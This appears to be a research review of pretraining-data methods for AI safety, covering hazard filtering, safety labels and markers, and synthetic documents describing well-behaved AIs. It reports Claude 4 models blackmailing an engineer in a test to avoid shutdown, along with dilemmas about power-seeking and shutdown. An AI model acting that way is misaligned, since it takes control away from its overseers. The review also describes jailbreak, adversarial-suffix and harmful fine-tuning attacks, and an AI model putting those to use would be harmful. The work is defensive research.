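Developers may want to remove other material to keep the model from learning what it contains. In *Deep Ignorance*, O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They used published research on topics such as dangerous viruses as a stand-in for secret knowledge.

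To build the filter, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 relevant papers, and kept 6,178 of them. They treated any document containing at least two of these terms as suspect. Their strong filter deleted all suspect documents, which made up 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main corpus. Their weak filter also deleted all suspect documents from the main corpus, but during midtraining it passed them to a small classifier, which let about half through. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training compute.

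In tests, the list of terms caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That second figure is probably lower for the real corpus. When the researchers ran the classifier on the flagged documents and deleted only those it rated more likely than not to be hazardous, they removed 0.94 per cent of the corpus, about a ninth of what the strong filter removed.

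This over-deletion did surprisingly little harm. The unfiltered model averaged 56.1 per cent on four general tests, compared with 55.5 with the strong filter and 57.9 with the weak one. O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with a public multiple-choice test, after removing questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The unfiltered model scored 43.0 per cent, compared with 35.4 with the strong filter and 34.0 with the weak one. In a harder version, where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, scores fell from 36.3 per cent to 24.4 and 26.8, about the same as guessing.

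The strongest result is that the filtered models resisted tampering. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of papers about biological threats, and the filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon undid those safeguards, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the amount used in pretraining, and the researchers accept that an attacker who can run a short attack can probably run a longer one. They expect that getting good data would be harder for an attacker than training for longer.

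Filtering pretraining data doesn't stop a model from using information supplied later in the prompt. When the prompt included a paper's abstract, models trained on filtered data could answer questions about it. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on a chosen topic, prevented this. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Adding deliberately false biology to the midtraining data gave no clear improvement over filtering alone.

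Larger models may benefit more from filtering. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters by filtering individual tokens out of the training data. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Filtering depends on finding most of the unwanted material, and according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), it fails if half the harmful examples go unlabelled.

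### Do the results conflict?

Li and colleagues tested whether a developer could reduce a behaviour, and their results favour keeping unwanted text in the data. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested whether an attacker with the model's parameters could restore missing knowledge, and their results favour deleting unwanted text.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what is being filtered out. Being toxic or agreeing to a harmful request is a tendency that needs no precise knowledge. A model trained without 4chan text can still produce the words and can copy the style from a few examples. Facts about a particular virus, however, are precise and come from a small part of the corpus.

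They tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another research group, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. When the prompt contained examples of harmful answers, the filtered model scored 0.85 for compliance with harmful requests, against 0.67 for the unfiltered one. After fine-tuning on such answers, the two scored almost the same (0.56 and 0.55). A stronger form of circuit breaking reduced the unfiltered model's score from 0.67 to 0.09, but the filtered model's only from 0.85 to 0.70. This is the closest result to independent support for Li and colleagues, but it is weak because a simpler form of circuit breaking worked better on the filtered model. That model's published name also suggests that its training data included rewritten documents and refusals, so removing harmful text may not explain the difference.

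To test whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject it knows little about, Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and rarely refused other questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the model trained without medical tokens learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which would not work for toxicity because toxic text consists mostly of familiar words. Probes on the filtered models also struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow one and forbid the other.

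The apparent conflict therefore mostly disappears, although Rathi and Radford's second model shows that crude filtering can damage control even when the target is knowledge. Hazardous facts are good candidates for deletion, preferably by removing small pieces of text. The case for keeping some examples of tendencies such as rudeness is reasonable but has had little testing. Many harms involve both knowledge and tendencies. A convincing scam needs some knowledge of how banks work and a manipulative tone, so a developer could delete detailed instructions for fraud but keep ordinary examples of manipulation. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly suggests adding good examples, putting some bad ones in a new context and deleting the worst. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) instead leaves toxic text in the corpus but reduces its influence during training. This made models up to ten times less toxic, but it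 is unknown whether they are also easier to steer.

Publishing the parameters weakens the case for keeping toxic text, because anyone can then switch off the steering and use the more toxic model. It also makes deleting hazardous knowledge more valuable, since deletion is one of the few protections that stay with the model.

### Finding the right share with pilot runs

Li and colleagues recommend choosing the share of unwanted text by experiment. A developer might train small models on corpora with 0, 0.1, 1, 3 and 10 per cent unwanted text, replacing clean text each time so that every model trains on the same number of tokens. The developer would then apply the planned post-training and steering at several strengths and plot toxicity against loss. The best choice is the smallest share that meets the toxicity requirement without exceeding the allowed loss.

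Small models can help guide this kind of choice. In *Olmix* (2026), models with more than 15 million parameters produced rankings of data mixtures similar to those from 1-billion-parameter models, while models with 1 million parameters were unreliable. Reliability also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that the correlation between small and large models' rankings was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at much lower ones.

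The choice of test also affects how data mixtures rank. In *Domain2Vec* (2025), the ranking hardly changed between models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, but it varied a lot between sets of test documents. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that very small models often score near chance on benchmarks, and that their loss on general text poorly predicts later performance. These studies ranked mixtures by how well the models predicted text or by their general ability, and nobody has shown that rankings by ease of steering also hold from small models to larger ones.

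The best share of unwanted material in a small pilot may not be the best share for the final model. The smallest of Merullo and colleagues' three models needed the most examples, and a pilot also trains on far fewer tokens than the final model, so its best share is likely to be too high. Running pilots at two model sizes and two lengths of training would show whether the best share rises or falls with each.

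Two measurements that take fewer resources could give an early warning. One compares the model's activations on pairs of texts that differ only in the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the differences between the pairs point in similar directions. The other scores how directly a concept in the activations feeds into the model's output. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.85 with steering success on an 8-billion-parameter model. Both studies compared different concepts or behaviours in finished models, so a developer would need to check whether the measurements also distinguish between data mixtures.

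A pilot for filtering hazardous knowledge has to use a model big enough to learn some of that knowledge from unfiltered data. Rathi and Radford's smaller models did so badly on medical questions, even without filtering, that their scores couldn't be used to judge the filter.

If the developer keeps too few examples of an unwanted tendency such as toxicity, probes will miss new kinds of toxic text, steering will raise the loss before it reduces toxicity much, and the model will start refusing harmless requests. If the developer keeps too many, the unsteered model gets worse while the steered one stops improving, as happened in Li and colleagues' models when toxic text exceeded 10 per cent of the data. A filter for hazardous knowledge is too loose if the model scores above chance on the hazard test or recovers the knowledge after a little fine-tuning. It is too strict if the model's scores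 fall in related subjects, such as ordinary biology.

A developer who kept too little toxic text could add more in midtraining. Merullo and colleagues found that timing made no difference, which is some reason to expect this to work. Hazardous knowledge in a finished model is harder to deal with, because even after it is removed, attackers can usually restore it with a short period of fine-tuning.

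## Labelling documents, and when to start

A developer who is unsure about a document can also keep it and attach a label, such as its source, its topic or a warning that it is unsafe. During pretraining, the model learns what text with each label looks like. Afterwards, the developer can supply a label to get that kind of text, or watch for signs that the model is about to produce a label that indicates unsafe text.

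### How a label becomes a control

Castillo and colleagues explain the mechanism with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. Without labels, a model has to infer the source from the words so far, and its prediction is an average over the possible sources:

*p*(next word | text) = Σ *p*(next word | text, source) × *p*(source | text).

For example, suppose "lol" would come next with probability 0.001 on Wikipedia and 0.05 on Reddit. If the text so far makes Wikipedia 70 per cent likely, the model gives "lol" a probability of 0.0157. If a user then adds some chatty sentences and Wikipedia drops to 10 per cent, "lol" rises to 0.0451. When a model has trained with labels and the developer supplies "Wikipedia", the second factor drops out and "lol" stays at 0.001. (A label in the prompt is still only text, hence Castillo and colleagues' separate channel.)

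Watching for a label only works if the model has learned to predict it. Developers often leave labels out of the loss, so the model learns to use them but not to produce them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes a compromise. Every document began with its type, language, domain and source, and the developers counted these labels towards the loss until they thought the model had learned to use them.

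### From control codes to web addresses

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to CTRL, a 2019 model whose training documents began with "control codes" such as their source. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used labels for quality instead. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, after a classifier had scored every sentence for toxicity and each had been given a "good" or "bad" marker at the start. When they began the model's output with the "good" marker, its average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. However, the same classifier chose the labels and graded the output, so any toxicity it could not recognise would be missed in both steps.

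Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the markers late. In an experiment on leaking personal details, the leakage score was 0.0013 with markers throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with markers in only the last half and 0.0023 with markers in only the last tenth. The model with markers throughout also resisted adversarial prompts better. After ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts, it leaked as much as a late-labelled model did after one round, though its score was still rising.

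Gao and colleagues used web addresses as labels, which take almost no work to add because most web corpora already record them. Their method, MeCo, puts the site's name in front of each document for the first 90 per cent of pretraining and leaves it out for the rest, so that the model also learns to work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way averaged 56.7 per cent on ten tests, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model, which needed 50 per cent more data to catch up. When the researchers kept the addresses in until the end of pretraining, the model's average when tested without an address fell to 50.3 per cent.

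Putting an address in front of a prompt also steered the trained model. A trivia site's address raised accuracy on a common-sense test from 54.7 to 60.9 per cent, and 4chan's address lowered it to 53.6. Made-up addresses worked too. Training with random strings in place of the addresses gave the same 56.7 per cent average as training with real ones, so the training benefit seems to come from grouping related documents. Labels would still need to be readable for a user to invent a suitable new one.

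MeCo's benefit may not be reliable. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce it with a different corpus and set of tests, where MeCo and ordinary training both averaged 46.7 per cent. Full web addresses raised the average to 47.8, but only when the prompt included five worked examples. Adding a quality score to the address lowered the average to 46.1. Labels for topic and format did not speed up training, but they could steer the output, so a developer who wants control should test for it directly.

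Fan and colleagues also made labels stronger by running the model with and without the label and exaggerating the difference:

score = score without label + *γ* × (score with label − score without label).

If a label raises a word's score from 2 to 3, setting *γ* to 1.5 raises the score to 3.5. This requires two predictions for every word.

Labels can also make a model worse at recognising unlabelled text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on sentences from 32 artificial grammars. After seeing five symbols and no label, a model trained without labels completed sentences correctly 81 per cent of the time. A model trained with full labels half the time never completed them correctly, and probes could not identify the grammar from its activations. With 25 symbols, the two models did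 about equally well. Presumably the labels gave the second model less practice at working out the grammar from little evidence. On real text, however, *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that training with more detailed labels made a document's topic easier for a probe to detect, even on unlabelled input. A developer who plans to monitor a labelled model should therefore test its probes on short, unlabelled prompts.

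### Identifying the source of a fact

If the label comes at the end of a document, the model is trained to predict the label from the text. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues used this to train models to name their sources (*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, 2024). They gave every document in the pretraining corpus its own identifier, then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the documents, with answers that included the right identifier. Because writing questions about a whole corpus would be too expensive, they tested whether the models could also cite documents that had appeared only in pretraining.

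An identifier lets a reader check a claim against the cited document, and a developer who finds a false claim could look up the document and search for similar ones. But a correct identifier shows only that the document contains the fact. The model may have learned the fact from hundreds of other pages, in which case deleting the cited document would change little.

### Marking unsafe text

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined labels with rewriting. Classifiers scored web text for harm from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the dangers. For example, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation about racism between a parent and child. Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request and explains why, and the researchers also turned these into educational articles.

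They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data, post-trained them, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. Such fine-tuning is harmless in itself but tends to make models refuse less often. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the model complies with.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
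| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Educational articles added | 20.0% |
| Unsafe text marked, with SafeBeam | about 8% |

Deleting every document with a score above 0 made the model less safe, which supports keeping some examples of bad behaviour. Before the fine-tuning on mathematics, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, so testing them straight after post-training would not have revealed these differences.

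The last row depends on a special marker that the researchers inserted at random places in unsafe text, where it made up 5 per cent of the length, and never in safe text. A model that has learned this pattern should predict the marker next with a probability of about 0.05 times the chance that the text is unsafe. A probability of 0.03 would therefore mean a 60 per cent chance that the text is unsafe.

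SafeBeam uses this probability while the model writes. It tracks several possible continuations, extends each by one token in several ways, and checks how likely the marker is to come next in each. It discards the half with the highest marker probabilities, then keeps the most likely of the rest. Suppose four continuations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and marker probabilities of 0.045, 0.005, 0.03 and 0.01. SafeBeam discards the first and third, even though the first was the most likely. Because SafeBeam only ranks the continuations against each other, half of them pass this step even when all are unsafe.

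When Maini and colleagues introduced the marker only during fine-tuning, the attack success rate after training on mathematics was about 30 per cent, nearly four times the rate when they introduced it during pretraining.

### Starting early or late

Maini and colleagues applied their changes from the first token. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether starting later was better. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text, refusals and markers after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of training. Until then, the models saw only safe text. A fourth model, which they call a 100 per cent start, saw only safe text throughout. They also trained versions without the markers.

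They tested each model with SafeBeam and with ordinary decoding, which here meant sampling each token from the ten most likely, in proportion to their probabilities. The table shows which starting point gave the lowest attack success rate.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
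| Requests with an adversarial suffix | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

Straight after pretraining, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary decoding. The attack in the last row used an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model likely to begin its answer with "Sure". The search did not try to keep the marker's probability low, so an attacker who knew about SafeBeam might do better.

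Starting early did not reduce general ability. Average scores on seven tests were 37.2, 36.7, 35.6 and 36.1 per cent for starts at 0, 20, 60 and 100 per cent. Most of the gap between the first and last figures comes from one trivia test (12.7 against 6.0 per cent), and without it the averages are 41.3 and 41.1. Models with an early start refused slightly fewer harmless requests under ordinary decoding and slightly more with SafeBeam, though with SafeBeam more of their remaining answers were helpful.

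Sam and colleagues also trained probes on 500 safe and 500 unsafe passages. The probes were best at telling them apart when the changes began at 0 per cent and included the marker. Without the marker, an early start helped only slightly. The effect was clearest in the last layer, which feeds directly into next-token prediction, so a model that predicts the marker well must have a direction for "unsafe" there. But ordinary decoding doesn't make the model use that direction when it chooses other words.

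That helps to explain why SafeBeam benefits from an early start. It relies entirely on the marker's probability, which Sam and colleagues suggest becomes more accurate when the model practises throughout pretraining. For ordinary decoding, they suggest that a model that first learns language and general knowledge from safe text can absorb the safety material more deeply, while an early start may teach it shallow rules. Another possibility is that a model with an early start is trained on more unsafe text, and ordinary decoding doesn't use the marker that flags it.

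The models that started earlier also saw more safety material, so the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. With SafeBeam, the earlier starts may have done better only because those models saw more of the material, and Korbak and colleagues' results with late markers have the same problem. Quantity alone can't explain the results for ordinary decoding, where the middle starts did best. A fairer test would give two models the same 240 billion tokens of safety material, one at the beginning of training and the other at the end.

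### Removing the need for special decoding

SafeBeam takes a lot of compute, since Sam and colleagues ran it with ten continuations at once, and without it the marker loses much of its benefit. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, blame the marker's random placement, which can put it before the unsafe words it is meant to flag. They instead put a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every passage of up to about 100 words. They follow each unsafe verdict with the token that ends a document, so the model learns to stop there under ordinary decoding.

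They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens this way and used the same format in post-training. It recognised 91 per cent of unsafe responses, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained on the verdicts only in post-training, though it also raised slightly more false alarms. After the model was fine-tuned on harmful examples, attacks on it succeeded 7 per cent of the time. The rate for Maini and colleagues' model stayed above 60 per cent in the same test, even with SafeBeam.

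This protection depends on the company controlling the model. Li, Tang and colleagues mixed a few of their own examples into the attacker's data and started each answer with the token that opens a verdict. Without those two measures, the attack success rate rose to 79.5 per cent after harmful fine-tuning and from 0 to 20.75 per cent after harmless fine-tuning. Someone who has the model's parameters can skip both measures, so verdicts offer little protection against them.

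Labels may still be useful alongside deletion. In an artificial world of drugs and symptoms, Li, Tang and colleagues deleted every text on which drug to use to cause a given harm. The model could still infer this from descriptions of side effects, and it answered 30.6 per cent of harmful requests when the attacker wrote the start of the answer. Deleting those descriptions as well nearly eliminated such answers, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73 to 54 per cent. Keeping the descriptions and adding verdicts cut the share of harmful requests answered to 7.6 per cent, with accuracy at 75 per cent.

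### Wrong labels and the cost of good ones

When unsafe text is rare, even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose 2 per cent of passages are unsafe, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 3 per cent of the safe ones. Only 38 per cent of the flagged passages are then unsafe, so the model learns that a marked passage is probably safe. Maini and colleagues used the higher of two classifiers' scores, accepting more false alarms to miss less unsafe text. A developer can check for this problem by having people label a sample of passages and comparing their labels with the probabilities the model assigns to the marker.

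Labelling costs depend on the size of the labelling model. Reading a token takes about a third of the compute per parameter that training on it does, so labelling a whole corpus adds roughly

labeller's parameters / (3 × trained model's parameters)

to the compute. Li, Tang and colleagues' labeller had 0.6 billion parameters, which works out at about 12 per cent extra for their 1.7-billion-parameter model but only 0.2 per cent for a model with 100 billion. Larger labellers can be impractical for small models. Gao and colleagues spent about 1,500 GPU hours having an 8-billion-parameter model write a topic for each document, roughly as much as pretraining their own model took.

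Labelling only part of the corpus would take less work. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google got good results on toxicity this way with its PaLM 2 model. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest labelling only the later part of pretraining for large models, because the advantage of starting in pretraining shrank as their models grew to 4 billion parameters. That might suit a model using ordinary decoding, but Sam and colleagues' results suggest it would weaken one that relies on SafeBeam. A developer therefore needs to choose a decoding method before deciding which part of the corpus to label.

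## Writing the intended assistant into the corpus

Besides labeling the documents in a corpus, a developer can add text that describes the assistant the model will later become. Large corpora already contain a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about machines that turn on their makers and research papers about deceptive models. If a pretrained model gets its idea of an AI from that writing, adding descriptions of the intended assistant may change that idea.

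### What a pretrained model expects of an AI

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) starts from the persona selection model, a theory that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, or personas, because knowing who is speaking makes the next words easier to predict. According to the theory, post-training makes some of these existing characters more likely to answer, rather than creating the assistant from nothing. The model's predictions are then an average over its characters, just as a model trained without labels averages over the possible sources of a text.

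Suppose a model has learned two AI characters, one steady and one scheming. In some dilemma, the steady character chooses a harmful action 5 per cent of the time and the schemer chooses it 90 per cent of the time. If the model has a 60 per cent chance of acting as the steady character and otherwise acts as the schemer, it chooses the harmful action 39 per cent of the time. Post-training that raises the chance of the steady character to 95 per cent lowers this to about 9 per cent. But if that chance falls to 70 per cent in a situation unlike anything in post-training, the rate of harmful choices rises to 30.5 per cent.

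Something like this may have happened to Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain that safety training at the time consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the test the model acted on its own and used tools. They think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

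The researchers then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of the values it wants Claude to have, along with stories about well-behaved AIs. The largest version of this data cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Post-training on only 3 million tokens of chats in which the assistant advised people on ethical dilemmas also reduced misbehaviour on three such tests, from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. The expectations from pretraining therefore seem to matter most in situations that post-training has not covered.

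### Adding examples of good behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model saw ordinary text, and another saw the same text without most of the writing about AI. The other two saw ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's, and the documents explained why the AIs rejected the alternative.

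The researchers tested the models on 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by letting it gain power or avoid shutdown. In one dilemma, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

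| Pretraining data | Dilemmas covered by the documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for every dilemma in the middle column, so part of the fall from 45 to 9 per cent could come from training on documents about the same dilemmas used in the test. But the model improved about as much on the other dilemmas, for which they had generated no documents. Adding good examples also worked much better than filtering, which removed about 9 per cent of the corpus. Classic novels rewritten to include a friendly AI helped much less than documents about specific dilemmas.

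All four models then went through the same post-training on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on examples of well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model pretrained on ordinary text. This gap may overstate what pretraining adds, because the safety examples in post-training dealt mainly with toxicity and dangerous requests. Post-training on dilemmas about power and deception might have narrowed it further.

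The added documents lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability from 49 to 45 per cent. Most of the drop came from two reasoning tests, where scores fell by 11 percentage points each. Tice and colleagues had the budget for only one run of each model, so they could not tell how much of the drop was due to chance.

### Letting the assistant speak during pretraining

Documents like these describe how AIs behave, but the assistant never speaks in them. Minder and colleagues inserted short comments in the assistant's voice, which they call reflections, into about 10 per cent of the pretraining documents. Another language model wrote each reflection in the first person, using a written constitution to comment on the text so far and citing the relevant articles. A special token before each reflection indicated that the assistant was speaking.

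The researchers added reflections to every document that a classifier had rated as harmful, and to an equal amount of harmless text so that the assistant would not appear only beside harmful material. Reflections averaged 53 tokens and made the corpus only 0.55 per cent longer. In tests on smaller models, third-person reflections barely improved how well the models followed the constitution.

The main experiment trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The reflections appeared throughout pretraining for one model and only in midtraining for another. Both models trained on the same tokens overall, so the experiment separates the effect of timing from the effect of quantity, which Sam and colleagues could not do with their safety data.

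On moral dilemmas that the reflections had not targeted, the early model chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often than the late model, which did no better than a model trained without reflections. The early model also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others put learning and creativity first. But the late model was at least as good as the early one at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to reflections strengthens the refusals that the model learns in post-training.

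The early model did better on the dilemmas only when its post-training data matched the reflections. To create matching data, the researchers had the reflection writer write new answers to 300,000 prompts in the same voice, guided by the same constitution. When they used the original answers instead, the early model lost its advantage. They call the link between the character learned in pretraining and the final assistant persona "binding". A company that post-trains someone else's model on its own conversations could therefore lose most of the reflections' intended benefit.

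To see what carries over from pretraining, the researchers removed every post-training conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited the article 21 per cent as often as it did with those conversations included, while an ordinary model never cited it. This shows that knowledge of the constitution carries over, but it is little evidence about values, because an ordinary model had no way to learn that the article existed.

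### Does it have to start early?

Tice and colleagues also tried adding their documents late, which gave most of the benefit. After post-training, a model that had seen documents about well-behaved AIs throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for a model that had seen them only in a billion tokens of extra training after midtraining. The late approach used about a tenth as much synthetic text. If that result holds generally, a developer can try several versions of the documents on one pretrained model without paying for pretraining again.

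This seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues' result, but the tests differ. Tice and colleagues' dilemmas closely resemble their documents, even where no document covers the exact question, while Minder and colleagues' dilemmas resemble the reflections less. Late training may be enough to teach a model what an AI does in a familiar kind of dilemma, but changing how the model weighs values in other situations may take longer. The two teams also used different kinds of text, and neither tried the other's.

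Size further complicates the comparison. In Minder and colleagues' smaller models, which had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, starting early rather than late reduced risky choices by only about 4 percentage points. A developer who ran only a small pilot might conclude that timing hardly matters.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives another reason to doubt late insertion. The company trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' documents after pretraining, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' dilemmas, good documents still led to better choices than bad ones, though the difference was smaller. In realistic chats and tasks with tools, there was no consistent difference between the two.

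Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. But they rewarded harmless behaviour, so the later training encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. OpenAI rewarded correct mathematics and code, so its results are probably better evidence of how well the effect survives training for other goals.

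### Explaining the rules before demonstrating them

Midtraining can also prepare a model to learn the right lesson from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2026, called model spec midtraining. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants a model to behave. The model first trains on many documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it, then on chats that demonstrate some of the behaviour.

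For example, a model might learn from chats to recommend cream cheese. If earlier documents explained this preference by cream cheese being affordable, the model should come to favour affordable things in general. If they explained it by cream cheese being American, it should favour American things. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this experiment on six models. They measured how much the documents and chats achieved together beyond what each achieved alone:

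*T*(both) − *T*(chats only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither),

where *T* is how strongly the model favours affordable or American things. This was clearly above zero in six of the twelve cases and barely so in one. In the other five it could not be distinguished from zero.

The method had a larger effect on a test of harmful actions like blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on chats alone reduced the rate of such actions in Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, from 68 to 48 per cent, and that midtraining before fine-tuning reduced it to 5 per cent. Baines and colleagues retested the published models and got almost the same results. With the newer Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning alone reduced the rate to 14 per cent, and adding midtraining lowered it only to 11 per cent in the repeat test.

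Midtraining is less reliable for rules that the fine-tuning examples leave out. Baines and colleagues invented a charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They described all seven clauses in midtraining but left two out of the fine-tuning examples. The largest model, with 110 billion parameters, followed these two clauses 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without midtraining. A 27-billion-parameter model improved only from 26 to 37 per cent.

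A model can also learn to describe a trait before showing it. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that early versions of Gemini 3 Flash could list the intended traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. For weeks, midtraining often caused severe losses of ability, but it eventually improved results on most of the team's safety tests.

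### A better default or easier correction?

Most of these results show how a model behaves when nobody tries to change it. A good default leaves developers less to correct, but it doesn't show how much work a correction will take. Kutasov and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and the constitution documents worked better together than either alone, so the documents seem to help with later training towards the same values. A developer may also need to train a model towards different values, for instance if the original ones turn out to be mistaken.

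Surprisingly, training on bad examples may make later correction easier. Tice and colleagues trained a model on extra stories about badly behaved AIs. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action less often than their model trained on ordinary text. They suggest that the stories made misbehaviour easier for post-training to target, much as training on toxic text may make toxicity easier to steer. OpenAI also found that documents about bad AIs sometimes led to better behaviour than documents about good ones, and offers a similar explanation. However, when Tice and colleagues added the stories late in training, the model still behaved worse than the ordinary one after post-training, so adding such stories on purpose would be risky.

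Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Correction would be particularly useful here, but Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on documents about well-behaved AIs gave no protection against this effect.

A developer could write the character so that it accepts correction. Some of Tice and colleagues' dilemmas concern shutdown and goal preservation, and their documents made models more likely to choose the action that leaves people in control. But choosing that action in a multiple-choice test doesn't mean that training can easily change the model's values.

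### Can developers reverse early values?

Minder and colleagues hope that values learned from the start of pretraining will be hard to dislodge, and they have some evidence for this. They trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry lessons. All the models followed the constitution less well afterwards, but those with early reflections still followed it better than the others. Varying the share of safety examples in post-training between 0 and 60 per cent made little difference to the models' values. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that models retain post-training material better through later fine-tuning if a little of it also appears in pretraining.

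The same persistence could make a mistake hard to correct. The constitution might rank two values badly, or the model that writes the reflections might have a quirk that nobody notices until it has appeared in 51 million documents. Google DeepMind had a small version of this problem in fine-tuning. The team wrote examples in which the assistant asked for clarification. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

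*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites experiments by Maini and colleagues and by Sam and colleagues as showing that behaviour from pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour from post-training. But those experiments tested whether safeguards survived attacks and training on mathematics, not whether a developer could replace one value with another. Training with a different aim can also weaken a value. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) tested models midtrained to show compassion for animals. After fine-tuning for helpfulness, they scored lower on compassion than the original model without midtraining. After fine-tuning on code, their scores did not differ significantly from the original model's.

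Baines and colleagues come closest to testing reversal directly. They midtrained their 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about either following the shipping charter or choosing the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned each version on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. When 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2 per cent) instead contradicted the midtraining, these rates fell to 13 and 46 per cent.

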